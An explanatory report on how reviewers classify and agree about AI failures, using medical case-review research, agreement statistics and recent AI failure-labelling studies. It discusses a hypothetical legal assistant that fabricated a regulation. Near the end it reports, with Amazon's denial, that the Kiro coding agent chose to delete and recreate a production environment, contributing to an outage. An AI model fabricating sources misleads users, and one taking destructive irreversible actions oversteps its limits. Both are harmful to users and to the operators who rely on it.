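Reflecting on a case may not be enough to correct for the influence of knowing its outcome. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors grade residents' handling of six ambiguous cases. The resident made the same oversight in both versions of a case, but the patient recovered in one and came to harm in the other. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, which is below the Dutch pass mark of 6. The supervisors then wrote detailed feedback, almost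 all of it about the resident's reasoning rather than the outcome, and graded again, but their scores didn't change significantly. Writing feedback is only one form of reflection, but the result supports hiding the outcome from reviewers rather than warning them about its influence.

### Judging what would have happened otherwise

Preventability is also hard to judge because reviewers have to imagine what would have happened under different care. In 2001 Hayward and Hofer published a study of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that physicians judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, but considered only 6 percent "probably or definitely preventable". The estimate for the same deaths differed nearly fourfold depending on the question, and the physicians did not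 all agree with each other.

Later studies found the same problem in other hospitals. *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates*, a review of 23 studies, found kappas as low as 0.10 for a single reviewer's judgement of whether a death was preventable. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* compared a five-point scale with a continuous one and found reliabilities between 0.2 and 0.3 for both. Zwaan and Singh recommend graded scales over a yes-or-no answer. These results suggest that a graded scale helps reviewers express doubt but won't make them agree.

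Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may also have preferred a particular result. The study followed widely publicised claims about the number of deaths from medical error, and a critic in the fall 2001 newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) suspected that many reviewers wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad. The critic offered no direct evidence and conceded that the 6 percent figure was close to an earlier estimate of 8 percent. Still, the suspicion would be much stronger if the developer's own engineers reviewed the tenant's complaint.

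The deployer's argument that the tenant should have checked the answer also relies on an imagined alternative, in which the tenant looks up the regulation, finds nothing and refuses to pay. Reviewers can confirm that the regulation doesn't exist, but they have no reason to expect much agreement on what the tenant would have done after learning this.

### Categories that reviewers apply consistently

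Prescribing medicines by computer in hospitals leads to errors that could hardly occur on paper, such as picking the wrong line in a drop-down menu. *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) presents a classification of how such errors happen. It separates the form of an error, such as a wrong dose, from its mechanism, such as selecting the wrong item, failing to edit a default, or entering an order in the wrong patient's record.

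Two pharmacists independently assessed 231 prescribing errors. Their agreement on whether technology had contributed had a kappa of 0.79. For the 63 errors where both thought it had, kappa was 0.80 for agreement on the mechanism. They could assign more than one mechanism to an error. About a quarter of the errors in the larger set on which the classification was based needed more than one.

The pharmacists first examined the order in the hospital's system, including how the prescriber had entered it and whether the notes recorded what the prescriber intended. Then they tried to reproduce the error in a test copy of the software, to see which options were next to each other in a menu or what happened if someone pressed "enter" without choosing. When the pharmacists disagreed, checking the record more closely often resolved it. For example, one pharmacist attributed a wrong dose to a mistyped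 body weight, but the record showed that the prescriber had correctly copied an outdated weight from the emergency department's notes. An AI assistant that accurately repeats an outdated handbook makes the same sort of error, and a reviewer who saw only the answer would misclassify it in the same way.

Raban and colleagues also avoided distinctions their evidence couldn't support. A prescriber may order a drug for the wrong patient by choosing the wrong name from a list or by using a record a colleague left open. Since the order looks much the same afterwards either way, they put both errors in one category.

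An older study of spine surgery had more mixed results. Mirza, Deyo and colleagues (2006), in *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, gave four specialists short accounts of 141 adverse events and asked for the most important cause of each. The scheme had 18 categories, 15 for errors and three for events without an error. Overall kappa was 0.35. Agreement was substantial, which they defined as a kappa above 0.60, for only four categories: technical error, failure in communication, systems failure and no error.

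The same specialists also rated how severe each event was. Their agreement was only fair (0.33) on a scale that mixed actual harm with the risk of harm, and rose to 0.74 on a new scale that separated the two. These figures come from different statistics, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result supports designing forms so that each question asks about only one thing.

### Why agreement varies so much

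Reviewers probably disagree much more about mental causes than about process steps because they have to infer the causes but can observe the steps. Raban and colleagues' mechanisms leave traces in the software, unlike Zwaan and colleagues' biases, and the agreement figures are almost as far apart as possible.

Agreement between reviewers seems to depend more on whether the record contains the answer than on whether the question is about an observable step or someone's thoughts. When the record doesn't contain the answer, the reviewer has to supply it by guessing what someone thought or imagining what would have happened. The spine specialists agreed on "systems failure", which is hardly an observable step. Preventability has nothing to do with anyone's thoughts, yet reviewers' agreement on it is very poor.

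There are several rival explanations:

- *Training.* The two pharmacists had helped to build their classification, and had compared notes after every 50 errors while doing so. The spine specialists had three one-hour sessions. But training didn't rescue Al-Mutairi and colleagues' earlier reviewers. In the English study, agreement that an opportunity had been missed fell from 20 to 13 percent between the first and second halves of the sessions, although the numbers were small.
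- *Fewer categories.* Choosing among seven main mechanisms is easier than choosing among 18 causes. This can't account for the result on biases, because for each bias the physicians only had to decide whether it was present.
- *Easier cases.* This one is harder to dismiss. Zwaan and colleagues deliberately used ambiguous cases, whereas the pharmacists' agreement on mechanisms covers only errors that both had already recognised as technology-related.
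- *Vague definitions.* Frank's summary lists unclear definitions of the biases among the experiment's limitations, and researchers were still trying to put the labels in order in *Clarifying the muddle* (2026). If two physicians understand "premature closure" differently, they will disagree even when they see the same thing in a case.

A proper test would compare reviewers' agreement on observable steps with their agreement on mental causes, using the same reviewers and the same cases. Marx and colleagues' reviewers recorded both, but the published agreement figures cover only whether there was an error. Te (2022), in a thesis on hospital case note reviews, describes the sources of reviewer disagreement as unknown. The explanation based on what the record contains fits the evidence best, but it is still a hypothesis.

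The distinction between the pharmacists' categories and the biases is still useful for AI failures. "The assistant cited a regulation that is not in the register" and "the search returned the neighbouring state's act" resemble the pharmacists' categories, while "the model was overconfident" and "the model got confused" resemble the biases. If a form offers labels like the last two, reviewers will probably record impressions.

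### A blinded review of the tenant's case

Medicine's experience suggests that a disputed AI output should be reviewed by at least two people with no stake in the result, using evidence assembled by a coordinator who takes no part in the rating. NHS England's *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality* (2021), a manual for reviewing hospital deaths, divides the work similarly. Each case gets a study number, and the document linking the number to the patient stays at the hospital. The manual requires a second review for only 10 percent of records. That may be enough to monitor the reviewers, but it wouldn't protect a tenant whose case fell in the other 90 percent.

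The coordinator releases the tenant's case in stages, and the reviewers record their answers at each stage before seeing the next.

| Stage | What the reviewers see | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The conversation up to the question, the system prompt, the date and the place | What a sound reply would need, such as asking which state the tenant lives in |
| 2 | The searches, retrieved documents and tool results, in order | Whether these contained the right rule, a wrong one or neither |
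| 3 | The assistant's reply | Each separate claim, its basis in the documents, and any hedge |
| 4 | The verified text of the law and the result of the register search | Which claims were wrong, which sources don't exist, and which step failed |
| 5 | The other reviewer's ratings | An agreed category or a continuing disagreement, with reasons |
| 6 | The tenant's loss and the labels proposed by the parties | The harm, with no change to the earlier categories |

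Experiments directly support withholding the outcome from reviewers until the last stage. They support withholding the parties' labels only by analogy, because they varied how a case ended and not what other people had called it. But a reviewer who has just read "the model never learned the tenancy rules" can easily fit the evidence to that explanation, and removing the sentence takes little effort. The coordinator should also remove the complaint, because it describes the loss.

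The evidence for reviewing cases in chronological order is weaker. Marx and colleagues used it to try to reduce hindsight bias but didn't test whether it worked. Another reason to use it for AI errors is that a reviewer who must write down what a sound reply needs before seeing the actual reply can't invent a requirement afterwards to match the failure.

The blinding will never be complete, because reviewers who see only replies that drew complaints know that something went wrong in every case. The coordinator can weaken that clue by mixing in replies that nobody complained about, including correct ones. The physician in Al-Mutairi and colleagues' study reviewed such a mixture, and two thirds of the records had no known error. Including correct replies also lets the coordinator see how often a reviewer finds fault with a sound reply before relying on that reviewer's verdict about the tenant.

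Both reviewers should submit their ratings before they talk, and the coordinator should keep those first ratings permanently. If the Swiss and English researchers had published only their agreed results, readers could not tell how many of the errors one reviewer had originally missed. The coordinator should write down the joint decision as soon as it is made. In the English study, nobody entered the decision on the form for 56 of the jointly reviewed consultations, and the lead reviewer had to reconstruct it from meeting notes.

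Reviewers need to be able to answer "cannot determine" at every stage and record why. A missing log is a different problem from a complete log that supports two readings, because the developer may be able to supply the missing log. If the evidence is only weak, reviewers can grade it, as Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues did when they classified missed opportunities as possible, likely or certain according to how much of the evidence was in the notes.

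How a review records unresolved cases matters as much as whether reviewers can answer "cannot determine". In the Swiss study, the two cases that both reviewers had rated "unsure" became "no error" after discussion. In the English study, a consultation didn't count as a missed opportunity if the reviewers still disagreed after joint review. These conventions make sense for a cautious estimate of how common errors are, but in a complaint they would decide every doubtful case in the company's favor, and the opposite convention would favor the user. Both "cannot determine" and disagreements that remain after discussion should therefore be recorded as separate results.

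The staged review takes time, and not every claim needs it. Two competent people will agree on whether a regulation appears in the register, with or without hindsight. A deployer with thousands of complaints could check such claims routinely and keep the blinded procedure for judgements such as whether the assistant should have asked for the tenant's state, or whether a muddled handbook gave it a basis for its answer.

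### A model can be run again

The comparison with medicine is limited when it comes to finding the cause of an error. A developer that has kept the model and the records can rerun the assistant on the same case as many times as it likes to see whether the error recurs. A physician can't diagnose the same patient again under the same conditions with no memory of what followed. The pharmacists came closest when they reproduced errors in a test copy of the prescribing software, but they could rerun only the software and not the prescriber.

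Retrospective reviews of physicians are a poor way to find gaps in knowledge, because a patient's record contains what the physician wrote and ordered, not what the physician would have answered if asked. According to *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, one investigation of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3 percent to a lack of knowledge, and other researchers argue that such studies underestimate its role. The assistant can still be asked after an error, so whether "30 days" was a slip or a knowledge gap should be settled by the re-elicitation test rather than by the reviewers. Reviewers should judge whether the test was fair and grade the replies without knowing which label each grade would support.

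Reruns can also replace some of the guesswork about what would have prevented an error. If the developer removes the outdated handbook, repeats the tenant's question 20 times and gets "60 days" every time, the result is far better evidence of the handbook's role than two experts' opinions. But reruns provide evidence only about the assistant, so they can't establish whether a more careful tenant would have checked the citation.

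Reviewers should see the results of reruns only after they have submitted their ratings of the original exchange. Otherwise, hindsight could again bias those ratings. A reviewer who already knows that the model usually answers correctly may treat the tenant's reply as an accident and look less closely at the documents behind it.

If the reviewer is itself a model, the coordinator can also give it the same case in two fresh conversations, one that mentions the tenant's loss and one that doesn't. Comparing the ratings lets the coordinator measure how knowing about the loss affects the review of the disputed case. Human reviewers would remember the case, so medical researchers have to compare different people or different cases to detect hindsight bias.

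## Measuring whether reviewers agree on the category

A company that publishes how many of its model's failures were slips, knowledge gaps and fabrications needs to know whether a second reviewer would have sorted them the same way. Counting matching labels overstates how well the reviewers agree, because two people who labelled at random would also match some of the time.

### Cohen's kappa for 100 failures

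Cohen's kappa corrects for these chance matches. If pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that any two reviewers could achieve beyond chance.

Suppose the developer of the legal assistant and one of its users, a tenants' association, label the same 100 failures on a form that accepts one label per failure. The numbers are invented.

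| Developer's label | User: slip | User: gap | User: fabrication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Gap | 5 | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| Fabrication | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 20 slips, 20 gaps and 15 fabrications, so pₒ is 0.55. The developer uses "slip" for 40 percent of the cases and the user for 25 percent, so if their labels were unrelated, both would choose "slip" in 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 percent, of cases. The same calculation gives 12 percent for "gap" and 9 percent for "fabrication", which makes pₑ 0.31:

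κ = (0.55 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.35

The two sides achieved about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. With a sample of 100, this estimate is not very precise, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.49.

### Where the two sides disagree

The developer and the user mostly agree on whether an error is a slip or a gap. In the 50 cases that neither of them called a fabrication, they chose the same label 40 times, or 80 percent. Chance would give 50 percent agreement, so kappa is 0.60.

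The developer and the user disagree mostly about fabrication. If slips and gaps are combined into one category, both reviewers choose "fabrication" in 15 cases and neither does in 50. The user alone chooses it in 30, and the developer alone in 5. Raw agreement rises to 65 percent because the ten disputes between "slip" and "gap" no longer count as disagreements. But with only two categories, chance agreement rises to 53 percent, so kappa falls to 0.26.

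The 35 disputed cases also lean heavily one way. McNemar's test measures this by comparing the two kinds of disagreement, here b = 30 and c = 5:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 25² / 35 ≈ 17.9

If each disputed case were equally likely to go either way, a value this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. The disputes between "slip" and "gap" are split five to five, so the statistic for them is zero.

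A one-sided pattern suggests that the parties have different thresholds or different interests. The developer may say "fabrication" only when a cited source doesn't exist, while the user says it of any claim without support. Or each may prefer the label that serves its interests. McNemar's test can't distinguish these explanations, but having the developer label 100 failures of a competitor's product, with the names removed, might. If the developer still rarely said "fabrication", a different threshold would be the more likely explanation. Self-interest would be more likely if the developer now used the label often.

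Scattered disagreement, like the five against five, usually means that the definitions are unclear or the evidence is thin. For example, the parties may never have agreed on how many right answers in a re-elicitation test make an error a slip. But a vague definition can also produce one-sided disagreement if each party reads it in their own favor.

The form may also have caused some of the disagreement. It accepts only one label per failure, so in the 30 cases where only the user chose "fabrication", both sides could be right.

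For the same reason, the 0.35 measures the dispute between the parties and gives little evidence about the quality of the categories. To test the categories, two reviewers with no stake in the result would have to label the same 100 failures. If they agreed well on fabrication, its definition would not explain the parties' dispute.

The table is still useful for weighing a single label. The user agreed with 15 of the developer's 20 "fabrication" labels, while the developer agreed with only 15 of the user's 45. If the developer applies that label to the tenant's case, against its own interest, the two sides probably have little left to dispute.

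### Krippendorff's alpha and rare categories

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers who have both labelled every case. Krippendorff's alpha also works with larger groups and incomplete ratings. It compares the disagreement that reviewers show, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected if someone dealt out all their labels at random, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The calculation uses pairs of labels on the same failure, so a failure with three labels contributes three pairs and a failure with only one contributes none. For ratings on a scale, such as severity from 1 to 5, alpha can also treat a one-step difference as smaller than a four-step difference.

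In the invented table, the developer and user together assigned 65 slip labels, 70 gap labels and 65 fabrication labels. Pairing these labels at random would give a disagreement of about 0.67. The observed disagreement is 0.45, so alpha is 1 − 0.45/0.67, or 0.33. This is slightly below kappa because kappa's chance term uses each reviewer's own label frequencies, while alpha pools the labels and treats the reviewers as interchangeable. The developer uses "fabrication" less than half as often as the user, and that difference counts as disagreement in alpha.

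Both measures can look surprisingly low when a category is rare. Suppose two reviewers check 100 failures for fabrication and disagree on six. If each finds 50 fabrications, kappa is 0.88. If each finds only five, kappa is 0.37, although they agree on 94 percent of the failures in both cases. Kappa is lower in the second case because two reviewers who almost always say "no" would agree on about 90 percent of failures by chance. The lower figure seems fair, because the reviewers agreed on only two of the eight failures that at least one of them called a fabrication.

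The same thing happens with real labels. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two people and the model GPT-5.6 Sol examine 42 failed attempts by AI agents at problems with checkable answers. For each attempt, they decided whether each of 17 kinds of error was present, such as a faulty check or a misread tool result, which gave 714 yes-or-no decisions to compare for each pair of reviewers. The model's labels matched the people's on 88.0 percent of decisions, on average, but kappa was only 0.54. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74 percent agreement, since most answers were "no".

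The two people did no better with each other, agreeing on 86.8 percent of decisions with a kappa of 0.47. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which leaves out the cases where both reviewers said "no". It is 1 if two reviewers mark exactly the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. The model averaged 0.61 with the people, who scored 0.55 with each other. Reporting only the 88 percent would make agreement on the same labels look much stronger.

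### Cut-offs are conventions

Researchers often compare their agreement score with a cut-off, but these cut-offs work loosely. For example, three 2026 studies of AI failures each report an agreement of 0.64.

- Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, obtained a kappa of 0.64 between two models that were classifying errors, and called it substantial.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, obtained an alpha of 0.64 between people who were looking for the step at which an AI agent's task failed. They called it moderate to substantial.
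- Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, obtained an alpha of 0.64 between three psychiatrists, and reported that it fell below the commonly recommended 0.67.

Kappa and alpha differ, but for most data they are too close to explain the difference in tone. Nobody derived the 0.67 cutoff from the harm a wrong label causes. A score of 0.64 is adequate for a developer that wants to know whether fabrications became rarer after an update, since many of the individual mistakes will cancel out in the totals if they don't all go in the same direction, but it is poor for a tenant whose compensation depends on one label.

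### Refining the categories together

The best-known agreement figure for AI failures is a kappa of 0.88, reported by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied systems in which several AI agents divide up a task. Their list of failures, called MAST, has 14 kinds, including repeating a step, withholding information from another agent and failing to notice that the task is finished. A kappa of 0.88 is very high for judgements about long records of the agents' work.

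Their summary mentions the 0.88 next to the 150 traces (logs of complete runs) that the researchers used to build the list, but the figure comes from far fewer traces. Six experts read the 150 traces to find the categories. Three of them then labelled five traces independently, discussed every disagreement and changed the list by rewording, adding, merging or removing categories. They did this three times, labelling 15 traces in all. The 0.88 is an average from "the final rounds". The discussions alone took about ten hours.

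This was a sensible way to write clear definitions, but the score measures agreement among the people who had just written them. It also provides little evidence about the rarer categories. An agent overstepping its assigned role accounts for 1.5 percent of the failures in the larger collection, so the 15 traces may well have contained no example.

Cemri and colleagues ran a harder test, in which annotators applied the finished list to traces from two systems that had not been used to develop it. Kappa was 0.79. This is the better figure to quote, though it also seems to rest on very few traces. The researchers released 21 traces that three experts had each labelled in these exercises, which leaves about six for the new systems.

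Reviewers can disagree even when they developed the categories themselves. The three psychiatrists had also developed their own scheme, which sorts the errors a model made when it rewrote psychiatric notes for patients. They could compare both versions of every note, but their agreement was only 0.64. One difficulty was that small changes in wording could matter clinically. In one note, "No suicidality" became a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts", which leaves out intentions and behaviour. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues count this as a clinical misinterpretation, but another reader might accept it as a fair plain-language version. A complete record leaves reviewers less to disagree about, but they can still differ about how much a change in wording matters.

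### Finding the step that went wrong

Identifying the exact step at which a long task failed is harder than deciding whether some kind of failure occurred anywhere in it. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 289 logs of multi-agent systems and recruited three experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI. Each expert went through every step of every log, marked the steps that contributed to the failure, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. The reviews took about 346 hours in total.

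The experts worked independently, and nobody told them which view of a good solution to take. They did have some shared guidance, though. Before hiring anyone, In and colleagues interviewed the candidates and tested them on sample logs with a common task description. They hired only those whose work they found correct and consistent.

Even so, all three experts flagged only 16.2 percent of the steps that at least one of them flagged. Exactly two flagged another 27.8 percent, and only one flagged the remaining 56.1 percent. These shares imply that when one expert flagged a step, a given colleague also flagged it slightly less than half the time.

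These percentages aren't comparable with a kappa of 0.88 because they aren't corrected for chance and they leave out the steps that nobody flagged. Including those steps would raise raw agreement considerably. But the percentages are close to what a developer wants to know, which is whether a second expert would flag the same step.

In and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is legitimate. In their example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, and so faults the step where they started writing code. Another thinks starting with code was fine and places the failure at a later step. Both analysts read the log correctly, but they disagree about what a sound solution would have looked like.

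That explanation is convincing for the example, but it may not hold for the whole 56.1 percent. Two experts could have overlooked some of those steps, or one could have marked them carelessly. Asking the experts to relabel some logs a few weeks later would help separate such mistakes from real differences of opinion, because an expert with a settled view of how the agents should have worked ought to flag the same steps both times.

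Chen and colleagues asked a narrower question and found more agreement. Their three annotators had to choose one responsible component and one decisive step for each of 220 failed runs. In the first round, before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The annotators appear to have divided the runs among themselves, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one annotator and how much evidence supports the two alphas.

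Unlike In and colleagues' experts, they also had a rule that the decisive step is the earliest one after which failure was inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent fails to catch it when checking, the rule assigns the failure to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until then. A rule like this makes reviewers more consistent by deciding the hard cases in advance, but it may not decide them well. In the tenant's case, it would move the decisive step from the model that invented the regulation to a citation checker that let it through, which many tenants would find odd.

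Fuller records also seem to help. Chen and colleagues reviewed an earlier collection of 184 failures whose logs contained only what the agents had written, without their instructions or inputs. They judged that in at least 21 percent of cases, a developer could not reliably locate the failure from the log. They then had models look for the decisive step in the 220 runs in their own collection. The best method that didn't rerun the agents chose the same step as the annotators 30 percent of the time with the complete record, but 17 percent of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. A deployer that gives reviewers only the assistant's replies should expect more disputes about where the error began.

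### Agreement on rare kinds of error

Translation researchers have compared error labels for years, using more detailed categories than those in most schemes for AI failures. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how often professional annotators and four models mark the same error in the same place. The table gives F1 scores for some of their categories, from most to least frequent, for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations.

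| Kind of error | People with people | Best of four models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Error in the source text | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Garbled characters | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Agreement is generally lower for the rarer categories, and all four models scored zero for several of them. Rarity explains only part of this. Awkward wording is one of the most common errors, but people agree on it much less than on omissions or garbled characters. Anyone can find an omission by comparing the two texts, and garbled characters are obvious, but awkwardness is a matter of taste. Reviewers could also find it easy to agree on invented sources, even in products where such errors are rare.

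Agreement was also low on overall quality scores, which the researchers calculate from the marked errors, with alpha well below 0.667 for every combination of people and models. People rarely agreed that a translation contained no error (F1 0.10), apparently because the texts ran to several paragraphs and someone could nearly always find a small flaw. Likewise, if reviewers may list every imperfection in a two-hour agent run, they will hardly ever agree that the run was clean.

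Overall kappa can be high even when reviewers apply one category inconsistently, so a company should report agreement for each category, along with the number of cases behind it. For a category with five cases in a thousand, the company may have to report "too few to tell". It could then collect more examples of that category and measure agreement on those.

### What calibration does

In calibration, reviewers label some cases, compare their answers and agree on how to apply the definitions before they continue. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement before and after such a discussion. The paper's method estimates how strongly each word of a prompt pushed a model towards a wrong word in its answer. In one case, a small model used a comma although the prompt forbade them. The estimates suggested that the word "commas" in the prompt had not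 made the model less likely to use one.

Two annotators independently judged whether these estimates showed why the model had failed. If so, they also classified the failure as giving too little weight to relevant words, too much weight to irrelevant ones, or both. The "before" figures cover three sets of problems, but the "after" figures cover only one, a set of programming tasks, so the table compares only those tasks.

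| Judgement | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Did the estimates reveal the cause? | 47% of 19 cases | 88% of 34 cases |
| Which pattern was it? | 58% of 12 cases | 83% of 24 cases |

The first improvement is too large to be sampling error, but the second could be, because the confidence intervals overlap. Tan and colleagues give only raw percentages, and with three categories, one of them very common, a fair part of the agreement in both columns would be due to chance.

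So a discussion can quickly make reviewers consistent, but it can't make them right. Two reviewers who agree to call every invented citation a "knowledge gap" will reach a kappa of 1, yet an engineer will learn nothing about the cause from that label. Low agreement limits how accurate the labels can be, because when two reviewers give incompatible labels, at least one of them is wrong. With high agreement, every label could still be wrong.

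Testing whether labels are valid requires evidence beyond the reviewers' own judgments. Reviewers can check an invented regulation against the official register, and a slip or a gap with the re-elicitation test. Tan and colleagues ran a similar check on their estimates. In 60 failures, they hid the words with the highest estimated influence, and hiding an average of 1.7 words was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong word. This is good evidence that the estimates find words that affect the model's choice. It doesn't confirm the annotators' labels, because a word can affect the choice without being "irrelevant" or having received "too much" weight.

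A coordinator can also create AI failures with a known cause, which is rarely possible in other fields. For example, the coordinator could swap the current handbook for an outdated one in a test copy of the tenant's assistant and collect the wrong answers. After restoring the current handbook to confirm that the errors disappear, the coordinator could mix these cases with real ones. The share of planted cases that reviewers traced to the handbook would measure their accuracy, whereas kappa statistics measure only agreement. Planted failures may be more clear-cut than real ones, so this share would probably overestimate reviewers' accuracy on real cases.

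Another useful check is to have a third reviewer, who took no part in the calibration, classify the same errors using only the written definitions. If that reviewer disagrees with the calibrated pair, the pair is probably relying on something the definitions don't contain.

### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

Chen and colleagues had their three annotators discuss the uncertain runs until they all accepted one answer, so the published labels are unanimous. This gives anyone testing a diagnostic tool a simple answer key, but the key doesn't distinguish runs the annotators agreed on immediately from those they argued about at length.

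In and colleagues kept the disagreement between experts. They ranked each log's steps by the share of experts who flagged them, so a developer can start with the steps all three found faulty. They argue that answer keys with a single correct step make diagnostic models look worse than they are, because a model gets no credit for naming a step that one expert would have chosen. On their ranking measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the best single model scored 0.44 on logs from hand-built systems, compared with 0.13 for random choices. This only partly supports their view, because a graded key is also easier to do well on, and 0.44 is still far from matching the experts' ranking.

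The right approach depends on why the reviewers disagree. If one of them missed a line in the log, pointing it out should settle the disagreement, and there is no reason to keep the mistaken label. If they have read the same lines but apply different standards, discussion can only lead to a compromise or to one reviewer's label being chosen. The coordinator can find out which is the case by asking each reviewer what further evidence would change their label. If either can name a document or a rerun, the coordinator should get it. If neither can, more discussion is unlikely to help, and both labels should stand.

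A complaint still needs a decision when reviewers disagree about the category. Someone with the authority can choose between the two recorded labels, but that choice doesn't make the other label an error. Suppose one reviewer thinks a muddled handbook gave the assistant a basis for "30 days" and the other doesn't. The deployer could compensate the tenant and leave "fabricated number" marked as disputed, because the tenant's loss is the same either way.

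### Models as reviewers

People can't read millions of conversations, so companies will have models do most of the labelling. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label more than 1,600 traces. Adding a few labelled examples to the definitions in the prompt raised the model's kappa with the experts from 0.58 to 0.77, though raw agreement rose only from 89 to 94 percent. The examples taught the model how these experts applied their own list, as a calibration session would. Almaghout and colleagues found no such benefit in their translation task, so examples may not help with every labelling task.

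In several comparisons, models agreed with a human reviewer about as well as a second person did. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the model agreed with the two people slightly better than they agreed with each other, although the confidence intervals overlap. It agreed much more with one of them (91.5 percent) than with the other (84.5 percent), so measured agreement depends on which people the model is compared with.

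Measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine the human labels. In a second exercise, Zhou and colleagues asked three people and the model to label what each step in an agent's log was doing, such as planning, reasoning or checking. The people labeled 60 passages without seeing the model's labels. The model's average kappa with the individual annotators was 0.64, while its kappa with their majority label was 0.87. A company could truthfully quote either figure for the same labels. Majority voting is useful because it cancels out individual mistakes, but it also dropped the five passages with no majority, which were the hardest.

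Both models and people seem to find it hard to tell whether a model didn't know something or failed to use it, which is the distinction that matters most to the tenant's developer. Sun and colleagues studied why models that can read images do worse when a question arrives as a picture of text. They sorted the errors into types, including "conceptual or factual recall" and "reasoning". To check the scheme, they had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each classify a sample that two human experts had labelled together. Kappa with the human label was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.69 for Claude. All three labels matched in 68 percent of cases.

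Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between recall and reasoning was the most contested, and that their main conclusion depends on it. They also told all the reviewers in advance that these two types cover about 90 percent of errors, which could have made the labels more alike. They describe the sample as 50 errors, which is small, but the published percentages fit 44, in which case the two models differ by three errors. GPT-5.2 helped draw up the categories and was one of the models whose errors the study examined, so it may have been reviewing some of its own work.

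That arrangement would be hard to defend in a dispute like the tenant's, even without evidence of bias. Running the same reviewer several times doesn't solve the problem either, because repeated runs aren't much like a panel. A study by In and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model disagreed with each other much less than different models did, and that combining models from different companies brought the results closer to the experts' ranking.

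Models also make mistakes that a person would rarely make. Almaghout and colleagues asked four models to quote each error they found and give its position in the text. At least 80 percent of the positions didn't match the quoted words. The researchers fixed this by searching for the quoted words, and a company could do the same. Without this step, most of the positions in its error log would look precise but be wrong.

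A person who sees the model's label first is not an independent check on it. Tan and colleagues had four models propose the first wrong word in each failed answer, then asked people to review the proposals on which at least two models roughly agreed. People approved between 86 and 97 percent, depending on the set of problems. These figures don't measure agreement between independent reviewers, because approving a reasonable suggestion is easier than finding the same word unaided. The effect of seeing the label may sometimes be small, but hiding it takes no extra work. When Zhou and colleagues displayed the model's suggestion for another 60 passages, people matched it 67 percent of the time, no more than on the passages where they couldn't see it.

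Many of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so their scores probably understate what a current model could do. But where people agree with each other with a kappa of 0.47, even a model that labelled every case correctly would often disagree with them, and nobody could tell from the kappa whether the model or the people were wrong. For such categories, the planted failures are a better test than any comparison with human labels.

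A deployer could reasonably have a model label every case, have people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and compare the two sets of labels for each category whenever the model or its prompt changes. Even a small prompt edit justifies repeating the comparison, because the prompt strongly affected one of the judges in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment. The sample should include failures that the model labelled as harmless or didn't flag, because people who see only flagged cases can't find the failures it missed. Cases that end in a complaint, like the tenant's, should go to human reviewers regardless of the model's label.

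## Separating the kind of failure from who is responsible

Two reviewers can agree that the tenant's "30 days" was a slip and the regulation was a fabrication without deciding who should reimburse the overpaid rent. A dispute at Amazon shows how easily people confuse the kind of error with who is responsible for it.

### "User error" at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025 a 13-hour disruption hit Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had played a part. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment",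 roughly the set-up that a service runs on.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which employees linked to another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere within Amazon. This dispute is about which part of the company had the problem, and it doesn't settle what the AI tool did.

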